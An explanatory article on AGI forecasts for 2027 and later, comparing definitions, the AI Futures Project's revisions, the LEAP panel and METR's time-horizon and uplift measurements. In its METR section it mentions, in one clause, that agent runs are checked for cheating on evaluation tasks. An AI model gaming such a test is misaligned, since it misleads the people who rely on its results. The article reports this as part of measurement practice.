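# Will AGI arrive by 2027, and would the first systems be fully general?

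## What AGI means and who has said it will come by 2027

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several other companies say they aim to build it, and since 2024 a number of researchers, company leaders and forecasters have predicted that it will arrive in or around 2027. They do not all mean the same thing by AGI. Some mean a system good enough to replace AI researchers, others mean a system with every cognitive ability of the human mind, and one well-known forecast gives the year without defining the term.

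Four technical terms come up often in these debates. A model is a trained neural network, a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. An agent is a model running in a loop. It takes an action with a tool, such as a web browser or a code editor, receives the result, and continues until the task is done. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts.

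A model's performance depends partly on its harness, which is the set of tools, context and feedback available to it. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes a controlled study in which researchers changed only the harness of the model GLM-5.1. Its success rate on 100 coding tasks rose from 52.5% to 65.5%. A claim that AI cannot do some task may therefore be true of a model only in a particular harness.

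### Where the term came from

Researchers hoped to build general AI long before the term AGI existed. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected in 1970 to see a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. No such machine was built, funders lost patience, and by the 1990s most researchers had turned to specific problems such as speech recognition.

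Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reproduces his definition. Gubrud meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. This first definition covers both the machine's abilities and the jobs it could take over.

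The term AGI caught on only after Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, took it up around 2002. They wanted a contrast with narrow AI, meaning programs that do one kind of task, such as Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess. According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, researchers adopted the new term to get back to the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, regards it as a pejorative that divided her colleagues into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time on games, even though the work on games later helped the whole field.

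The meaning of AGI has since shifted. Mitchell notes that robots kept failing at simple physical jobs like folding laundry, and that definitions of AGI then dropped physical tasks. They came to cover cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", which could include physical work. Most of the claims about 2027 concern only work done at a computer, so a robot's failure to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would not refute them.

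### Generality and performance level

The phrase "general intelligence" combines two properties. Generality is how wide a range of tasks a system can do, and performance level is how well it does a given task, usually compared with some group of people. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator and the first large language models (models trained on huge quantities of text to predict the next word). A calculator is far better at arithmetic than any human but can do nothing else, so it has a superhuman performance level and almost no generality. The early language models were general because they could attempt a poem, a summary or a piece of code, but they were barely coherent and did most tasks badly.

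Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived with language models, because the models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas's explanation is that predicting the next word well, unlike playing chess, requires a system to learn grammar and a great deal about the world, and that a system that masters it can then do an unlimited set of other tasks.

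Other pioneers of the field disagree, for different reasons. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet; it would be more compact than a person, would have read less, and would learn better. Goertzel, who has used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finds that it lacks a creative spark and does nothing he could not do himself, though it works faster. Bach is objecting to how the system learns, while Goertzel's objection is closer to one about performance, at least on creative work. Neither denies that the models attempt a very wide range of tasks.

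Researchers at Google DeepMind turned the distinction into a grid in 2023. It separates narrow systems from general ones and grades their performance from "emerging", roughly the level of an unskilled person, up to "superhuman". They classed ChatGPT as a general system at the emerging level. Whether a system counts as AGI therefore depends on which level of performance is required, and much of the disagreement over dates comes from people requiring different levels. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, the top level.

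### Threshold, date and probability

A usable forecast about AGI specifies a threshold that the system must reach, a date by which it will do so, and a probability. Changing any one of them changes the claim, even if the headline stays the same.

AGI forecasts can appear to differ by decades because they use different thresholds. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean commentary, compares several groups of forecasters by what they set out to predict. One is LEAP, a panel of experts and practised forecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026. The panel's median year for AGI was 2050, with AGI defined as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, focuses much of its work on a lower threshold, the automated coder. Lifland,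 Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define this as an AI good enough that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, the median date for an automated coder given by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, was mid-2028.

The gap of some 22 years reflects differences between the forecasters as well as between their definitions. Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's colleagues, offers a cleaner comparison because he forecast two thresholds himself. In April 2025 his medians were 2030 for a superhuman coder and 2031 for AGI in the strong sense of beating top experts at virtually everything. He expects AI that can code to speed up the rest of AI research, which would shorten the time between the two. The choice of threshold matters much more for anyone who doubts that speedup.

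"By 2027" can mean before the year begins or before it ends, and "early 2027" has no agreed last day. Forecasts omit the probability more often than any other detail. Someone who says that AGI "could" come in 2027 may mean a one-in-ten chance, but a listener may take it as a promise.

### The claims for 2027

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did much to popularize the 2027 date. In his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that "AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible". His threshold was models able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. "Strikingly plausible" is a weaker claim than "likely" and doesn't specify a probability.

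In a March 2025 submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an autumn 2025 analysis by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, quotes this prediction and describes Anthropic as the only AI company known to have an official timeline. Anthropic avoids the term AGI, but its threshold for powerful AI is higher than most definitions of AGI. The submission describes systems with intellectual abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. An earlier essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, adds that such a system can use a computer in every way a remote worker can and carry out tasks lasting days or weeks without supervision, and that its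 owner can run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed.

The probability Anthropic assigns to its forecast is hard to pin down. Redwood Research points out that "we expect" sounds like more than 50%, while the company's other statements use words like "could", which suggest something nearer 25%. Redwood settles on about 50% as a charitable reading. Powerful AI in Anthropic's sense should be able to automate AI research almost completely, along with most scientific research and remote office work. Redwood would therefore count the forecast as failed if AI systems clearly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. It gave powerful AI by early 2027 a chance of around 6%, mainly because it would require progress far above existing trends. That estimate is now a year old, and progress has since sped up, as the forecasters who made the most famous 2027 claim have acknowledged.

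*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues on 3 April 2025, is a story that narrates month by month how a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds ever stronger AI agents. It has two alternative endings and draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Many readers took the title as a firm prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the page saying that they did not know exactly when AGI would come, that 2027 had been the single most likely year in their view when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

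The modal year of a forecast is the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, and the median year is the one by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that it will have arrived. The two differ whenever a forecast has a long tail, as forecasts of AGI usually do, because arrival cannot be earlier than today but could be decades away. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spread the other 48% thinly over later years. The most likely year is then 2027, but the cumulative chance is only 28% by the end of 2027 and 42% by the end of 2028. It passes 50% during 2029, so the median year is 2029. This forecaster can truthfully name 2027 as the most likely year while giving a 72% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of it.

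The mismatch in *AI 2027* was accidental. When the team began its first draft in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median was 2027. By February 2025 it had slipped to 2028, and the team considered setting the plot a year later but decided that the rewriting would take too long and change little. Lifland told an interviewer in AXRP's *50* (2026) that everyone on the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, or close to it. His own median for AGI at publication was 2031.

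Several news outlets misreported the AI Futures Project's forecasts in January 2026, after the group released a new forecasting model with later dates. The Guardian reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline, and the Independent, Inc, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post ran similar stories. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the errors. Some articles implied that the group had once been confident AGI would arrive in 2027. Most compared the old modal year with a new central estimate, although these are different statistics. Several also credited Kokotajlo with numbers that came from Lifland's settings in the model. The group took some of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians prominently.

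Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035. The trend reversed in April 2026, when Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding had progressed faster than they expected. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved up from late 2029 to mid-2028.

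Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the largest revision on 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect superhuman AI researchers at some point in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean AI researchers so good that a company would rather have them alone than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. The biggest reason for the revision was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, largely thanks to AI.

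So the team's view is now much closer to the one that newspapers wrongly attributed to it in January. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts have changed so much that a quotation from either man is of little use without the month he said it. By the group's own reconstruction, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022, and it later moved to 2030. Lifland's was 2060 as recently as 2021.

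Other claims give much less detail. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, has named several years. METR cites a press report that he predicted "full AGI" by 2029. In April 2024 he told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably come the following year, or within two years. Digital Applied's *AI in 2026* (2025), a vendor's year-end forecast, lists him among those who had predicted 2026. "Smarter than the smartest human" sets a very high performance level but doesn't specify the tasks, so it leaves open how general the AI would be.

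The least detailed prediction appeared on 8 October 2026. Nathan Benaich, an investor in AI companies, publishes an annual survey of the field with predictions for the next twelve months, which he grades a year later. The last of the nine in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) reads, in full, "AGI 2027." Some of the others are far more exact, such as the prediction that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without a model upgrade. Benaich has a respectable record. Of his 69 predictions graded since 2018, 33 (48%) were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. But those grades mostly depended on conditions that somebody could check. Lee objects that the AGI prediction has none, so nobody can tell in advance what would count as a miss. It was already true under the loosest definitions of AGI when Benaich wrote it, but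 it is unlikely to come true under the LEAP panel's definition.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, often appears in the same lists, though his dates fall after 2027. In an October 2026 interview with the Wall Street Journal, he put AGI two to three years away, between late 2028 and late 2029. *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* (Hunt, 2026) quotes him as saying "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer". A Chinese report on the interview, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), describes his demanding threshold for AGI, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and traces his earlier estimates. In April he thought AGI very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five years, give or take one. Setting that margin aside, the far end of his range moved from mid-2031 to late 2029 in about four months.

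Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, wrote in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026* that "We won’t get to AGI in 2026 (or 7)." He judges progress by a list of tasks he drew up for a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. By his count, no system had solved more than four of them by the end of 2025.

The recent record supports only a mild discount on company leaders' forecasts, even though they have money riding on these dates and the psychologist Alison Gopnik has called AGI little more than "a very good marketing slogan". Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts, the public and above all superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) had expected too little. Company leaders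 had mostly expected too much, but only slightly: what they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen. Applying the same ratio to Anthropic's forecast, which looked roughly two years ahead from March 2025, gives a range from early 2027 to early 2031. This calculation is crude, because a pattern from 18 months of results may not hold for a threshold as high as a datacenter full of Nobel Prize winners.

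## How forecasters arrive at dates from 2027 to 2050

Forecasters reach a date for AGI in one of two ways. Some choose a quantity they can measure, such as the length of the tasks that AI completes, and extend its trend until it reaches a level they consider sufficient for AGI. Others ask many people for estimates and report the median. Extrapolation has mostly given dates between 2027 and the mid-2030s, while a large panel of experts in 2026 gave 2050.

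### Extrapolating computing power

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument for AGI by 2027 is now mainly of historical interest, but later forecasters kept its basic structure. He tracked "effective compute", the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. By his estimate, both factors were growing about threefold a year, so effective compute was growing about tenfold. It had grown by a factor of 30,000 to a million between GPT-2 in 2019, which he compared to a preschooler, and GPT-4 in 2023, which he compared to a smart high-schooler. He expected it to grow by another factor of about 100,000 by the end of 2027, alongside improvements that would turn chatbots into agents. He reasoned that a second jump of similar size would bring models to the level of an AI researcher.

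The growth in computing power was real and fairly easy to measure. The weak step is converting it into ability, because "preschool child" and "high-school student" are not units of measurement, and nobody can calculate how much ability a 100,000-fold increase adds. A better extrapolation needs a measure of ability itself.

### Measuring ability by the length of tasks

METR introduced such a measure in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, six times each,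 checks the runs for cheating, and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, P(t) is the agent's chance of success, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which that chance is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures task difficulty and has little to do with how long the agent runs, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

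Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. METR found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024. The speedup turned out to be real, and Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By mid-2026, most people who followed the graph cited a doubling time of four months.

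Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and added much longer tasks to the suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows 10-fold each year, compared with 3.3-fold when it doubles every seven months.

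AI progress in 2026 has been faster than some forecasters expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits her forecast of 14 January, when the best measured time horizon was about five hours. Her median for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave only a 20% chance to anything above about 40 hours, a working week. METR then estimated the next Claude Opus model at about 12 hours. The analysis *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because recent growth came partly from companies devoting a rising share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, and that share can't keep rising for long. The slowdown had not shown up by November.

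To get a date from the trend, a forecaster also has to decide what horizon is long enough. Suppose the horizon was 40 hours in November 2026. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 2.1 doublings away, and a year is about 2,000 hours, or 5.6 doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach one-month tasks in mid-2027 and one-year tasks in mid-2028. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, it would reach one-year tasks in early 2030.

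Time horizons alone don't give a date for AGI, or even for an automated coder. The AI Futures Project, which used them as its main input until this summer, concedes that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

Forecasters also disagree about the shape of the curve. An AI that could manage any project a person can would have no upper limit on its horizon. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so some forecasters expect each doubling to come faster than the one before. METR found that a plain exponential fitted models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. This is only limited evidence against a hyperbola, because it is hard to tell apart from an exponential until late.

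### How far to trust the time horizon

For anyone extrapolating from METR's graph, an error in the horizons' growth rate matters more than an error in their level, though much of the criticism concerns the level. If every horizon were ten times too long, correcting them would add 3.3 doublings to the wait, or one year at the present pace. If the doubling time were twice as long, the remaining wait would double.

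Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, objects in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the people METR hires have never seen the code before. An employee who knew it well might need far less time, in some cases perhaps a tenth. METR agrees that its two-hour tasks resemble what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. On the calculation above, even a tenfold difference would push the forecast back by only a year or so.

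The 50% success rate is a more serious limit. METR reports that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the mixed third. A company would need much higher reliability before dismissing its programmers. With β = 1 in the formula above, a model with a 40-hour horizon at 50% has a 10-hour horizon at 80% and a 24-minute horizon at 99%. Raising the 99% horizon to 40 hours would take 6.6 more doublings, about two years at the current rate. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks to estimate them.

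METR's suite also ran short of hard tasks. The version METR (2026) released in January had 228 tasks, of which 31 took eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31, and the lengths of the rest were estimates. Cotra reports that the 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour Opus estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had noticeably inflated the horizons of recent models and had affected older ones less. It also warned that results were becoming more sensitive to statistical choices as models neared the top of the scale. From May it labeled measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The longer tasks added in November were meant to fix this.

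Two outside statisticians have checked whether the trend holds despite such problems. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. A systematic error in those times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. It could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but this possible bias remains untested.

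ErnestScribbler assumed that a tenfold increase in task length is equally hard for AI at any starting length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found it false. Difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the fast growth while models were crossing that easier range may therefore reflect how task length is scaled more than how much the models improved. But the best models had passed that range by early 2025, and their horizons have doubled at least as fast since.

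METR's graph covers only self-contained, precisely specified tasks that a program can score, so it doesn't provide evidence about other kinds of work. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning in which a program checks whether an answer is right, and AI companies have put more effort into coding than into any other skill. Agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole, and not only by automatic tests. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives rough estimates of how much horizons vary within software alone. On tasks that are especially easy and cheap to check, they were about 20 times longer than on METR's suite. On tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work, they were a half to a third as long as on METR's suite. A model with a 16-hour horizon on METR's graph would then have a horizon of about two working months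 on the easy-to-check tasks and less than a working day on the companies' own.

The growth rate of time horizons carries over to other kinds of work better than their level does, at least on older data. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to benchmarks in other areas, including self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface, and found similar exponential trends at very different levels. The recent acceleration may be limited to fewer kinds of work. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found a speedup on three measures but noted that all three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

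METR's November update also included tasks that test judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were asked to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, and nobody has yet measured how fast models are improving on them. If judgment is improving as quickly as coding but from a lower starting point, that delays AGI by a year or two. If it is improving slowly, the coding trend is little help in predicting when AGI will arrive.

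### The uplift model

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project switched its preferred measure to coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up programmers. Uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon, but it is much closer to what the group wants to predict. Forecasters can at least make a sensible guess at the uplift from an automated coder, meaning an AI that a company would keep over its human programmers if it had to choose.

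The simple version of the model has three inputs and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. The subtraction is there because useless AI has an uplift of 1x, not zero, so the part that AI contributes is the excess over 1. If u₀ is the uplift today and d is the doubling time in months, then after t months

uplift = 1 + (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

and the time needed to reach a target uplift U is

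t = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20x for an automated coder. The doubling time applies to the gain, which is the uplift minus 1, so the gain has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings, which is about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026 gives May 2028.

Other defensible inputs give quite different dates. This table keeps the target at 20x and changes the other two.

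| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3.5 months | 2.66 | mid-2027 |
| 4x | 5 months | 2.66 | September 2027 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 4.25 | November 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| 1.2x | 3.5 months | 6.57 | July 2028 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 6.57 | spring 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 8.89 | spring 2030 |

The target uplift affects Kokotajlo's date least. The group's full model puts the uplift of an automated coder at 32x in the median case, and using that figure instead of 20x adds only about three and a half months. The present uplift affects the date a great deal, and the evidence on it conflicts. A METR study found uplifts between 1.04x and 1.2x, though METR thinks these are too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Anthropic's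 employees reported an average of 4x in an internal survey in April 2026. Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7x for all the labor that goes into AI research, of which coding is the part that AI speeds up most. Kokotajlo settled on 2x after weighing these estimates.

The doubling time is also based on the Anthropic surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain above 1x therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because the second model in the surveys, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then raised it to 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that growth was slower.

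Employees may well exaggerate how much AI helps them. The group replies that exaggeration would distort the doubling time only if it grew. That is true, but the two surveys also differed. The 1.25x was a median among people chosen for their heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4x was a geometric mean. Gains near zero are also hard to measure. If the true starting figure had been 1.5x, which a programmer could hardly tell from 1.25x by introspection, the gain would have grown sixfold, not twelvefold.

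In the full model, the doubling time shortens as an automated coder approaches, because AI takes over the last coding tasks that only people could do. Growth in computing power, the number of human researchers and the automation of AI research all feed back into the rate of progress. An alternative version of the model is based on revenue. In it, the leading AI developer's annualized revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and the authors guess the revenue at which coding would be fully automated.

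Three versions of the forecast, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave similar dates for an automated coder. Kokotajlo was struck by this because he had guessed the inputs without working out the results, and he became slightly more confident. I would give the agreement less weight than he does, because the versions share most of their structure and the same people guessed the inputs for all three. They also acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored their existing views.

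Lifland and Halstead both adjust the model's output. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for flaws that nobody has spotted. He did the same in 2025, when the group's older model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder and he chose 2030, which he now thinks looks closer to right. Halstead found the model's forecast overconfident, so he cut the chance of an automated coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035.

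### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The group's median dates moved later during 2025, then earlier during 2026. In this table, AGI means AI that matches or beats the best human experts at nearly every kind of cognitive work.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI 2028 | AGI 2031 |
| January 2026 | automated coder late 2029, AGI end of 2030 | automated coder early 2032, AGI start of 2035 |
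| April 2026 | automated coder mid-2028, AGI about 18 months earlier than before | automated coder mid-2030, AGI about 18 months earlier than before |
| August 2026 | slightly earlier than in April | slightly earlier than in April |
| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

Kokotajlo and colleagues based their April revision mostly on evidence from coding. They cited the continued growth of METR's time horizons and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. They also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting automated research sooner than the group did.

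The group also runs a separate check that needs no model of uplift or horizons. *AI 2027* made many dated predictions, so the group can compare them with events, estimate how fast reality is moving relative to the story, and adjust the remaining dates to match. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put progress at about 65% of the story's pace in February and later revised that to about 75%. By August the estimates ranged from 70% to 90%, depending on which predictions they counted and how they averaged them. A steady 75% would bring an automated coder in mid-2027, and 60% would bring one in early 2028. The method assumes that the rest of the story, including its very fast final months, is right apart from its overall pace, and comparing the early predictions with events can't test that assumption.

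The group's recent dates all assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it. The group admits that it was unclear about this before August, and that some members had assumed it while their published materials implied the opposite. The condition matters more now that over 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement calling for an international effort to develop ways of managing the speed of AI development. Anyone who expects such an effort to succeed has reason to expect later dates than the group's.

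The November revision shows how much a single new input can affect these models. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7x speedup due to AI. Their August model had put the chance of such a speedup so soon below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive.

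They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in research judgment gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI does gave late 2027, and employees' reports of uplift gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of the full model that matched the 1.7x figure, the median moved earlier, to February 2027. It moved later again when they also required the runs to match a 1.2x speedup in May.

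The group's methods give dates that span about 17 months, and most of them depend on numbers from one company. METR said it would not be surprised by any speedup between 1.3x and 3x. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Forecasters outside the company can't check the figure that moved the dates most. This justifies wider uncertainty in both directions, but hardly justifies returning to the August forecast, which gave the speedup less than a 1 in 25 chance.

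### Why the LEAP panel says 2050

The LEAP panel answered its questions between 20 April and 11 May 2026, before most of this evidence existed. Its superforecasters gave a median year of 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the exact question, whose terms account for much of the gap between these medians and 2027.

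To count as AGI, a commercially available system must "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", judged by how people performed in 2025. It must do so "on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that they perform". Running it must cost "no more than 5x the cost of equivalent human labor".

LEAP's question requires AI to pass the test in every occupation. If AI passes for programmers in 2028, for accountants in 2031 and for psychotherapists in 2045, the answer is 2045 at the earliest. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the date for the slowest occupation, and the more unevenly AI improves, the longer the gap between that date and the one for programmers. An automated coder has to pass in only one occupation, and only well enough that its owner would choose it over the human staff.

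The cost limit can only push the date later, since a system that meets the standard at ten times a person's cost doesn't yet count, but it's unclear how much later. Wiblin cites a Redwood Research analysis which found that AI completed METR's software tasks at around 3% of what a person would cost. The limit is more than 150 times that, so it hardly matters for routine coding. It could matter for the hardest tasks, where a company may have to run a model for a very long time or many times to match an excellent professional.

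The panel's answer of 2050 is conditional. The Institute first asked for the probability that more than half the panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and the median expert gave 80%. It then asked in what year they would agree, assuming that they do, and the median answer was 2050. Multiplying 80% by the 50% conditional chance gives about a 40% chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens in the late 2050s, between the experts' 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The experts also gave a 25% conditional chance by 2039, or about 20% overall, so the panel as a whole was far from certain that AGI is decades away. These overall figures are approximate because medians from different questions don't combine exactly.

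Its members still expected AI to matter in the meantime. When asked to rank AI's likely impact by 2040, experts most often compared it with electricity, and they gave a 35% chance that it would rank higher, alongside agriculture or the rise of humans. Both experts and superforecasters had raised their estimates since the summer of 2025.

LEAP's short-range forecasts are easier to check, and the panelists were too cautious. They predicted the longest time horizon at 80% success that METR would report by the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened and before it closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. That was almost all of the rise the panel had expected over eight months.

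The median expert expected AI to reach an eight-hour horizon at 80% success in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. Going from 1.5 hours to 8 takes 2.4 doublings, so the experts' median implies a doubling time of about 20 months. The measured doubling time had been seven months for years and was by then about four. The experts' forecast for the end of 2026 had assumed roughly the seven-month rate, so the typical expert expected the trend to continue for the rest of the year and then slow sharply.

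By November, models were completing week-long tasks at 50% success. With β = 1 in METR's formula, this corresponds to 10 hours at 80% success, which would already satisfy the eight-hour question. A flatter curve would leave the best models just short of it, but 2030 looks very late in either case.

How much this should count against 2050 depends on why the experts gave that year. Someone who expected overall AI progress to slow down soon has been wrong so far and should move to an earlier date. But METR's graph gives no reason to change the forecast of someone who expected rapid progress in software and slow progress in fields such as management or teaching, because it doesn't cover those fields. The published medians don't show how many experts held each view.

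### How wording changes the answer

Small changes in a survey question can also move experts' answers by decades. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. They asked others the same question about every occupation, and the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date should not come after the first. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled date in mind and were reacting to the wording.

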